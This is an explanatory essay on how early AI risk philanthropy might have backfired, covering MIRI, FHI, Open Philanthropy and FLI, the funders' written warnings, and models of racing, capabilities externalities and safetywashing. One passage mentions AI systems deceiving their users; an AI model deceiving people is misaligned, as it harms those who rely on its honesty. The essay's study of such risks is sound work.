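# How AI Risk Philanthropy Could Backfire: Early Funders' Warnings and What Happened

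## The first AI risk funders and how a grant can do harm

AI risk philanthropy is giving intended to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research on making AI systems safe, policy work, and training for people who might do either. It began in the early 2000s with a small group of private donors, and the sums were tiny for well over a decade. Even so, some of the donors worried that their money might do damage, and enough time has now passed to check those fears. Between 2011 and 2017, they and their advisers wrote that grants could speed up the technology, feed hype about it, discredit the cause, lead to bad regulation or antagonise the researchers whose help they needed.

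Accident risk is the danger that an AI system causes a catastrophe nobody intended, for instance by pursuing a badly specified goal so effectively that its operators cannot stop it. Misuse risk is the danger that people deliberately use a capable system to do harm, as a weapon or for surveillance and social control.

In 2015 most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, worked on neither. Open Philanthropy, soon to be the field's largest funder, first examined the field that year in a write-up now online as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its staff found very few researchers dedicated to these problems, and fewer still with expertise in machine learning. Some prominent figures thought the subject hardly worth anyone's time. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial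 Intelligence*, cites the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars.

### The donors and the groups they paid

The oldest of the groups, and the first charity devoted to AI risk, is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It originally aimed to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it changed direction in 2005, after its staff came to think AGI might harm or even exterminate humanity.

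The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other early centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, a few years after MIRI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on ideas from both groups and brought them to a much wider readership. Each group ran on only about $1 million a year. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 in 2013.

Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune in technology, was MIRI's lead donor in its early period. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, the Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000 over the institute's lifetime, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $1,631,447. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, then a volunteer group led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark.

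Both men also invested in AI development. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AGI, and that Thiel became its first investor. Tallinn was an investor in DeepMind too, and a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* profile. Thiel has since turned against the cause. In a September 2025 lecture, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of what a modern Antichrist would look like, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

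Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, which changed the scale of the field. The gift followed an FLI conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter in which leading AI researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial." Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported that Musk said he agreed with them. FLI used the money for a grants competition, in which nearly 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million and 37 projects won funding. One award of £1 million went jointly to FHI and the Cambridge centre. The field was so small that this shared award would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

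Open Philanthropy joined the competition as a second funder. It had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and most of the money came from the couple's Facebook wealth. GiveWell's staff had been talking to MIRI and Tallinn since 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers kept showing an interest in MIRI. Many people around the project also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

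Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, and in May 2016 Karnofsky announced that it would be a major priority for the year. He gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. By Campos and Schiff's count, Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. It has given MIRI $15.9 million in total, nearly ten times what either Thiel or Tallinn gave directly.

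The funder has changed its name twice, which makes old documents confusing to read. It began as GiveWell Labs (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026) and then became the Open Philanthropy Project, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a change it presented as part of a plan to advise many donors rather than mainly one couple (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

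It is also much bigger. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking expected to commit over $1 billion to the field that year, compared with $168 million in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 2026 totals for thirteen funders that add up to about $1.85 billion, though this counts some money twice because the funders also give to one another.

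The sums donated in 2015 were small compared with what companies were spending. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and that the backers of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory Musk had helped to found, had committed $1 billion. A donor with a few million dollars a year could dominate research on AI risk and still account for a tiny share of spending on AI as a whole. It is therefore easy to believe that the early funders shaped the small field they paid for, but believing that they changed the pace of AI itself requires a further link, such as a grant that reached a laboratory at the right moment, or a person or an idea that moved from the safety field into the industry.

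### Backfire and counterfactual effect

A grant backfires when it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant.

Suppose ten cars a year crash at a blind junction, and a residents' group pays to widen it so that drivers can see. Drivers then go faster, and the next year there are fourteen crashes. But a supermarket opened nearby in the same year, and with the extra traffic the old junction would have had thirteen. The counterfactual effect of the widening is therefore one extra crash, so it backfired, but by much less than the increase of four suggests. If the old junction would have had sixteen crashes, the widening prevented two, even though crashes went up. And if the council had already planned to widen the junction a year later, the group's effect, good or bad, lasted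 only that year.

The council's plan is the closest match to the disputes about AI. Critics accuse the early donors of acceleration, meaning that a given level of capability came sooner than it otherwise would have. The dispute is over how much sooner, and hardly anyone argues that AI would not exist without those donors. Acceleration is a backfire only if the earlier arrival leaves people less ready for the danger.

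Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. The junction could at least be compared with similar junctions nearby, but AI has a single history, so any estimate of the counterfactual rests on a judgement about what other people would have done. Campos and Schiff explain this with a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, her grant may add little, because one of them would probably have found her results anyway. If nobody else would have studied the subject, she bears most of the credit and blame. The long argument over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI also depends in large part on whether OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere.

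Open Philanthropy applied this test to its own grant of $1,186,000 to the FLI competition. Musk had capped his money for that round at $6 million, and it had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the full amount if the winners included any one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy concluded that without a second funder, the additional proposals would very probably have received nothing from the competition. It also thought it fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere, and acknowledged that this lowered the grant's "expected counterfactual impact". Without the grant, the competition would certainly have funded fewer projects, but the total number funded from all sources might not have been much lower.

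Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because this was the field's first formal competition and its staff did not want good academics to be rejected and demoralised. This was a form of field-building, which means paying for people, institutions and careers so that a research field grows. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, described field-building as the core of the strategy. He wanted professors who could take on students, students who cared about the problems, and workshops where they could meet, all in place before transformative AI arrived. The largest academic grants at that point had gone to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

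Counterfactuals are even harder to estimate for field-building grants, because most of their effects come later and through other people. A doctoral student may spend a career on safety, or may take the same skills to a company that is racing to build AGI. Dewey acknowledged that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term course of civilisation, and he proposed tracking the growth of the field, which could at least be measured. This is a sensible stopgap, but it cannot detect a backfire, because a field can grow just as fast while some of its work makes matters worse.

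### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about whether AI risk philanthropy backfired tend to run three questions together.

- Did the feared event happen?
- Did the funders contribute to it?
- Was the result bad on balance?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Records show that crashes at the junction went up. Whether the widening contributed depends on the supermarket and the council. Even if it did cause one more crash, it may have let ambulances through faster and saved more people than the crash hurt.

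Regulation, which Open Philanthropy raised as a risk of the FLI grant, illustrates the distinction. If a legislature passes a law on AI, the event has happened. Groups funded by AI risk donors may have drafted the law, lobbied for it without effect while a scandal got it passed, or had no part in it. Whether the law is bad is a separate question, and people who agree on every fact about its origins can still disagree about that.

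The last of the three questions is the hardest, and better records would not settle it. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental groups can measure water quality or carbon emissions, while people trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have nothing comparable to measure. They describe a community split over whether safety-minded companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have done good or harm overall. Some think it is better for these companies to lead the field than less careful ones, while others hold them largely responsible for the AI race. Both camps could accept the same estimate of how much the early donors sped up AI development and still disagree about whether the money was well spent.

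Some kinds of evidence answer these questions better than others. The funders' own documents show what they feared and when they wrote it down. Arguments about incentives can make a backfire plausible but cannot show that one happened. Records of grants and board seats give the amounts, the dates and the names of the people who had a vote. The history of technical methods helps in judging who else was close to the same idea and how long they would have needed to reach it. Press coverage, bills and campaign spending show public alarm and the political reaction to it, but these usually have several causes that are hard to separate. Surveys and experiments come closest to measuring an effect directly, but they mostly measure what researchers and the public think about AI and whether a warning changes their minds.

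## What early funders warned of in writing

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. The published record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), also includes the six weeks of emails that followed.

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one very different from what they imagined, and that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky had a milder worry, that the institute's work would not help and the effort would do more good elsewhere. He compared the institute to people who knew nothing about bombs preparing tips for a bomb squad that might not be coming.

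Most of the exchange is about wasted effort of this kind. Karnofsky expected that people would build AI tools good at one sort of thinking long before anyone built AGI, and that these tools would quickly redo everything the institute had done. Neither man suggested that the institute might bring AGI forward. Karnofsky even urged it to make commercial products along the way, in "benign areas" such as speech recognition and translation, to earn money and prestige and show that its staff were competent. That was a sensible test, but it would have put a safety charity to work on capabilities. Translation was also less benign than it looked, because in 2017 a team at Google designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for that task.

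Tallinn raised the danger of a race. He wrote that if several groups had powerful systems, each would be under great pressure to make its own the strongest. Karnofsky agreed, but did not think this danger mattered much to their argument.

### The 2012 case against the Singularity Institute

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued at length that the institute could do harm and explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it.

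Karnofsky's argument depends on a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that nearly all existing software ran as a tool, or easily could, and that AGI probably would too. The institute assumed that AGI would be an agent and was trying to work out which goals would be safe to give it, a project it called Friendly AI.

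Karnofsky thought the institute's plan for a safe agent would almost certainly fail. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the agent was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once somebody switched it on. Nobody would have tested the theory by experiment, and by the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake in the goal or in the AI's model of the world would be enough to cause catastrophe. He therefore thought that anyone the institute persuaded would be giving up a safer design for a more dangerous one. He concluded that if the institute's work had any effect on the risk of human extinction, it would increase that risk, though he thought it was far more likely to have no effect.

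This harm occurs when donors fund an argument that AI developers believe, and that leads them to build the wrong thing. It depends on developers listening to the institute, and Karnofsky did not think many did.

Karnofsky also thought that withholding donations would do more for the institute's mission than giving, partly because losing support would push it to improve. He noticed that Thiel, one of its best-known supporters, seemed to want faster innovation in general, which was odd for a backer of people who expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. He thought it possible that Thiel gave because of the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, or to increase interest in ambitious technology. He raised this possibility only to show that the institute lacked real endorsements, though it comes close to a worry about hype.

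Karnofsky gave up most of this case within three years. He explained why in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked in AI, and began to suspect that most had no such arguments and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

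He saw no AI researcher make anything like the tool argument against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it appeared in 2014. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and came to think agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he considered the problem of giving AI the right goals a real risk.

The distinction still appears in Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation of the field, which Coefficient Giving keeps online. It is used there as one reason for uncertainty about the danger, and no longer as a reason to think that MIRI's work was harmful.

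### Academics, and a dispute over secrecy

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and Amodei met MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser (then its executive director), to argue about its strategy. Karnofsky and Amodei brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a list of disagreements, agreed by both sides, and a 62-page transcript.

Yudkowsky thought MIRI should solve the problem because civilisation was not dealing with it. Karnofsky answered that the problem was far too hard for one small team and needed a field like string theory, with a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics. Muehlhauser objected that he spent much of his day trying to reach academics, so the dispute shifted to which academics to reach and how. The visitors wanted less emphasis on mathematicians and more on Steinhardt's colleagues in AI. They also thought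 academics could work from a plain English description of a problem, while Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of each problem before anyone else could take it up.

Steinhardt made a sharper complaint in the transcript (MIRI 2014), telling Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge other people's ability by how far they agreed with things Yudkowsky considered obvious. A group that judged people this way could keep recruiting for years without finding out that it was wrong.

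Muehlhauser then raised an objection that none of the visitors had mentioned, suggesting that the real disagreement might be over whether to work on the problem in public at all. People could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build AGI, he said, and somebody would. Yudkowsky said the two overlapped so much because about 10% of Friendly AI was the part about goals, and the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. He had said earlier that he could not imagine everyone learning to build a Friendly AI without somebody having known how to build an ordinary AGI five years before. On this view, a large, open research field would spread the knowledge needed to build a dangerous AGI before anyone knew how to build a safe one.

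This clear warning about acceleration came from the people asking for money, three years before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its first grant. Karnofsky treated it as a fair question. He proposed looking at how earlier dangerous technologies had developed, and guessed that people tend to become serious and cooperative once they recognise a technology as dangerous. As examples, Amodei said that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had at one time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

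The risk Muehlhauser raised depended on what the academics would work on. MIRI's research was very abstract. Its best-known problem, the "Löbian obstacle", concerned how a program could trust a successor that reasons in the same way, and Yudkowsky said at the meeting that it might turn out to be irrelevant to real AI. Such work seems unlikely to have sped up anyone's product. But Karnofsky wanted to recruit Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on systems that learned from data, and their safety research was the most likely to be useful to industry.

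Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would ever understand the safety case. He said a group of AI leaders might get $100 million out of them by making a "brouhaha" about needing AI against terrorists. He was complaining about politicians, but the remark also shows how a campaign about the dangers of AI could end up advertising it, if the audience remembers only that AI is powerful.

### Regulation and the first grants competition

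Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation has a section on whether funding the field could lead to unwarranted or premature regulation. Its staff thought that people understood the risks and the policy options too poorly for anyone to be calling for regulation yet. They accepted that their grants might bring it about anyway, but guessed that the opposite was more likely, for three reasons, as Coefficient Giving's copy sets out:

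- More careful thought about policy would make unnecessary rules less likely.
- Governments might regulate AI eventually whatever donors did, and earlier attention could make the rules better.
- If the public saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously, it would see less need for government to step in.

The last of these reasons is the most doubtful. The staff conceded that technical research could also draw attention to safety problems and so make regulation more likely. And if the danger isn't under control, research that reassures people delays rules they need. The other two reasons assume that careful analysis reaches lawmakers before a scandal or a scare does.

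Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which publicly explains its contribution to the FLI competition, repeats the worry about regulation and again expects the grant to help on balance. Its staff thought the biggest risk was that the research would turn out to be useless. They did not list faster AI or hype about AGI among the risks. In a footnote, they wrote that research aimed at capabilities might neglect the problem of making AI's reasoning understandable. A donor who picks neglected subjects is less likely to speed up the industry, although the staff did not make that argument.

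The same document describes how the competition may have put off some of the researchers it was meant to attract. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. The applications were long for so little money, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between rounds. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed to this, and might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the approach based on many-layered neural networks that was then at the cutting edge of AI. Open Philanthropy resolved to put more emphasis in future on having people from the relevant field check the application process and the messages to applicants beforehand.

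### The warnings and safeguards of May 2016

Karnofsky's fullest list of dangers is in his May 2016 post on the new priority, now on the Coefficient Giving website. He thought it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good."

In Karnofsky's main example, donors and advocates draw attention to AI risk, and the media respond with crude or inaccurate stories. These stories make premature or counterproductive regulation more likely, and AI researchers who oppose such regulation become hostile to any discussion of risk. Karnofsky believed that the bad coverage had already begun and that advocates had contributed to it. He also thought researchers might turn hostile even if no government acted, merely because they expected talk of risk to invite regulation.

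He thought that grants could set this off, because people paid by Open Philanthropy to think about misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. But he also thought that exaggerated attention had already made premature regulation a "live risk", even without donors' involvement. He was therefore still interested in funding institutions that could judge when regulation was advisable, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future.

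Karnofsky feared that early regulation might drive research underground or abroad, or slow down AI systems that posed few risks and did a great deal of good. This matters for the later dispute about acceleration because he saw slower progress as a drawback, whereas someone who thinks acceleration was the main harm would see it as a benefit. A donor could not fully guard against both dangers at once, since taking care not to provoke regulation meant giving up one of the few things that might have slowed the technology down.

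In the other chain of harm, funders encourage particular lines of research without enough input and support from leading researchers, and people might then take all work on AI risk less seriously. Karnofsky acknowledged that such input was hard to get because these researchers were extremely busy.

He also saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber" where his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. The FLI grant shows how small the circle was. Open Philanthropy disclosed, among other ties, that one applicant was a paid scientific adviser to the funder, that five had worked for or been associated with FHI, and that MIRI's new executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The previous director, Muehlhauser, had become a GiveWell analyst.

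That year, Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's account of his change of mind that he would now give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism took seriously, and would be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea. He had a good reason, since the experts turned out not to have studied the question. But these changes left him relying more on the community whose influence worried him, with a weaker outside check on it.

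Against these dangers, the May 2016 post promised several safeguards:

- **Wide consultation.** Staff would seek advice from AI researchers and from people working on risk before making major grants. They had already held 25 conversations with researchers outside their usual circle, and had made a particular effort to find sceptics.
- **Technical experts in the work.** AI researchers would help judge which problems and people were promising. Open Philanthropy would not have joined the FLI competition if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners.
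- **Attention to AI's benefits.** Staff would act and communicate in a way that reflected Karnofsky's view that progress in AI would be good on balance.
- **Caution about predictions.** They would prefer work that could be useful in many different futures, and would formally review the staff time spent on the cause after about a year.

These safeguards were well suited to avoiding needless offence. They offered less protection against an echo chamber, because Open Philanthropy still chose whom to consult and decided how to interpret their answers. They did very little to prevent grants from accelerating AI development. A machine learning expert can judge whether a problem is solvable and whether an applicant is good, but none of the safeguards required anyone to check whether solving the problem might also make AI more capable.

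### What Muehlhauser found in the history of other fields

Muehlhauser then looked for evidence that young fields damage themselves in these ways. He chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both grown very slowly. Cryonics preserves people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only about 250 people have undergone it since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. In both fields, the early advocates went to the general public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of scientists in the closest established field, which was cryobiology for cryonics and chemistry for nanotechnology. Those scientists resented that the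 newcomers got so much attention, and some wrongly suspected that they were getting a lot of money too.

By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists then repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to exclude cryonicists, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely left Drexler out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science. This hostility was close to what Karnofsky had feared, and it arose without any threat of regulation.

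Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this had held back cryonics or nanotechnology. Both fields rest on claims that may be false, and that alone could explain their slow growth. The detailed story about cryonics also comes from a partisan. Even so, nanotechnology had already influenced thinking about AI risk. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology and had "tried academic engagement and it didn't work." Muehlhauser's history suggests that this engagement may have failed because nanotechnology's advocates had annoyed the academics first.

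His study of bioethics, however, suggests that a new field can succeed despite hostility from an established one. Philanthropists and other funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The new bioethicists annoyed many doctors and still took over medical ethics, because American doctors had neglected it. But bioethicists could write textbooks and advise government commissions without much help from doctors, whereas Karnofsky wanted AI researchers to do the safety research themselves, so their goodwill mattered much more.

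### When acceleration and hype appeared

In his 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that rapid and unexpected progress would give society less time to prepare, and that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions. But he did not suggest that his own grants could contribute to rapid progress or to such a race. He ended with six reservations. Only the one about media coverage and regulation describes a way to make matters worse, and the others are about being wrong or wasting effort.

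The omission is understandable. The field he was funding was tiny, and he thought transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away. He also counted OpenAI among the efforts to reduce the risk. Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI.

Karnofsky did address both dangers later, on his blog Cold Takes. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023), he imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The friend accepts the first idea, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second, and sets off to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky's remark about terrorists ten years earlier had involved the same mechanism, but Karnofsky was now warning about it in advice to people who wanted to help. In *What AI companies can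 do today to help with the most important century* (February 2023), he urged companies to avoid hype and acceleration and to release fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. ChatGPT had come out a few months before, and the hype and acceleration were already under way.

| Warning | Author | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to prevent a disaster may cause it | Amodei, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | May 2011 | People act on a mistaken picture of the danger |
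| Safety theory may increase the risk | Karnofsky | 2012 | Builders accept the theory and make agents instead of safer tools |
| Open safety research may speed up AGI | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, in MIRI | October 2013 | Most of the knowledge needed for safe AGI also helps to build unsafe AGI |
| Funding may bring premature regulation | Open Philanthropy, on Coefficient Giving's site | 2015 | Attention to the field prompts governments to act before anyone understands the options |
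| Publicity may turn researchers hostile | Karnofsky | May 2016 | Crude coverage raises the threat of regulation, which researchers resent |
| Policy grants may reward alarm | Karnofsky | May 2016 | Grantees seek attention for the issues they work on |
| Poorly chosen research may discredit the field | Karnofsky | May 2016 | Funders promote it without support from leading researchers |
| Funders may overrate the cause | Karnofsky | May 2016 | Advisers and the effective altruism community reinforce their views |
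| Early publicity may stunt a field | Muehlhauser | April 2017 | Advocates seek fame before results and insult neighbouring scientists, who exclude them |
| Talk of AI's power may start a race | Karnofsky | January 2023 | Listeners grasp that AI is powerful and miss the case for caution |
| Hype may speed up AI | Karnofsky | February 2023 | Companies' demonstrations and papers draw in more effort before the world is ready |

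## Arguments that safety funding can raise the risk it aims to lower

The early funders wrote little about the risk that safety grants could speed up AI. A grant can do this through the people it trains, the methods it pays for, the warnings it spreads, the good reputation it gives a company, or the new competitor it helps to start.

### Five routes from a safety grant to faster AI

A doctoral student who learns to train large models in order to study their flaws also gains many of the skills companies want for making models more capable. Some students will take a company's offer, but a grant adds little to AI progress if the student would have joined the industry anyway, and it may even have delayed them by a few years. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that people can also speed up AI while staying in safety work. He writes that safety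 jobs at the big AI companies offer a lot of money, enjoyable problems and the approval of friends, and that the work makes those companies more powerful.

The industry can also use safety methods without hiring the people who invented them. Much safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Customers want that too, so Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety". Alignment makes products more attractive, which speeds up development, while the kinds of safety that nobody can sell remain underfunded.

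Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a "capabilities externality". In their example, a model may become more truthful by becoming more honest, better at judging how sure it should be, or more accurate, and greater accuracy is a gain in capability. They advise researchers to focus on honesty and calibration, and to measure whether a new method also raises general performance. Open Philanthropy's 2016 safeguards did not include this measurement. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship when he proposed it.

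Some researchers have since described possible side effects of their own work. According to *The Expertise Problem* (2022), better reward modelling, in which a program learns to predict what people will approve of, could bring the danger sooner and let people with less expertise train advanced systems. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on making AI more transparent and easier to control, suggests that people may worry less about AI deceiving them and that developers may then race harder.

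Drivers went faster when a junction was widened and they could see better, and AI companies may respond to safety advances in a similar way. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which every company gets a cheap new way to make its AI safer. A few years later, their products are as risky as before because each company has used the extra safety to run a more powerful system and keep up with its rivals. The benefit lasts if companies are already so close to the limit of performance that they have nothing to gain by taking more risk. Small safety advances may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones. Risk can also rise above its starting level in the model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Its main finding is that competition can cancel a grant's benefit, which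 would waste the money without increasing risk.

Warnings can speed up AI development because anyone who warns about AI also has to say how powerful it could be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI and assumes that it would transform the world. That assumption gives each team a reason to finish first, even if that means skimping on safety. A persuasive warning may spread the same assumption to people who had never held it, like the friend in Karnofsky's 2023 example. The effect should be largest on newcomers, since a company already trying to build AGI learns little from hearing that AGI would be valuable.

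A donor known for worrying about AI can also make a company look trustworthy. Investors, recruits and officials may take the grant as a sign that someone careful has vetted the company. The grant could then attract far more money than the donor gave, though the donor's records would show only the original sum. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes firms that seek such a reputation by presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. But an endorsement matters less to a company that already has famous founders and rich backers.

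Finally, a donor may help start a lab because it promises to be more careful than the others, but the new lab also adds a competitor. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams, and extra enmity between them, can increase the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and in Gan's main case each lab races harder as more labs join. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace. A careful lab therefore does some good in a race already under way, but much less than a rule that binds everyone.

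Funding a developer because it promises greater care may also improve safety less than donors expect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers differ little from their competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on their general attitude to risk. A game is very different from a company, but the result suggests that donors should ask what a careful lab would do if it fell behind.

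### A break-even calculation

Suppose, as an invented example, that a grant cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, and that each month of lost preparation time adds 0.05 percentage points. If the grant also brings AI forward by two months, it adds 0.1 points of risk, which cancels its benefit.

Now suppose the grant goes to a lab whose existence brings AI forward by 12 months. If the lab had a 90% chance of finding the money elsewhere, there is only a 10% chance that it exists because of the grant, so the expected loss is 1.2 months and the grant does more good than harm. If that chance was 70%, the expected loss is 3.6 months and the grant does more harm than good.

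| Chance of finding the money elsewhere | Expected loss of preparation | Risk added | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 months | 0.06 points | 0.04 points lower |
| 83% | About 2 months | About 0.10 points | About zero |
| 70% | 3.6 months | 0.18 points | 0.08 points higher |
| 50% | 6 months | 0.30 points | 0.20 points higher |

The example assumes that the grant provides its 0.1 points of safety whether or not someone else would have funded the lab, perhaps because the donor made the lab promise to publish its safety research. If the benefit comes only from the lab's existence, the chance of other funding reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it can't turn a bad grant into a good one. A donor who argues that the lab would have raised the money anyway must therefore also explain what the donation achieved.

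Investors' offers and pledges give some evidence of the chance of other funding, but estimating it still takes guesswork. Nobody can measure the other inputs, which are the risk of catastrophe, the grant's effect on it, the months of acceleration and the risk added by each lost month. Modest changes in these numbers can determine whether the grant helps or harms. If a lost month adds 0.025 points instead of 0.05, the grant breaks even at four months, and the one that did harm at 70% now helps slightly.

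The harm from losing a month is especially uncertain. It may be large because safety researchers need time with each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress runs twice as fast, they can use each generation for only half as long before the next replaces it. In Gan's main scenario, one more month of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, forty times the figure in the example. But Gan assumes a 75% risk at full speed and considers only the last stretch of development, after AI has automated machine learning engineering. A month lost ten years earlier could matter far less. Delay can even increase the risk. In Gan's model, this happens if the danger comes only from having AI in use and is the same at every level of capability, because delay then prolongs people's exposure.

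### The doomed climber

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make an argument that does not depend on speed. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. A bystander should refuse to give it to her, because the chalk will get her higher without stopping her fall, and a fall that would have broken a few bones might then kill her.

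The argument about AI has the same form, with four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

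It follows that nobody should provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend this to ordinary precautions, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously allow them to become more dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe, and consider three kinds of reply.

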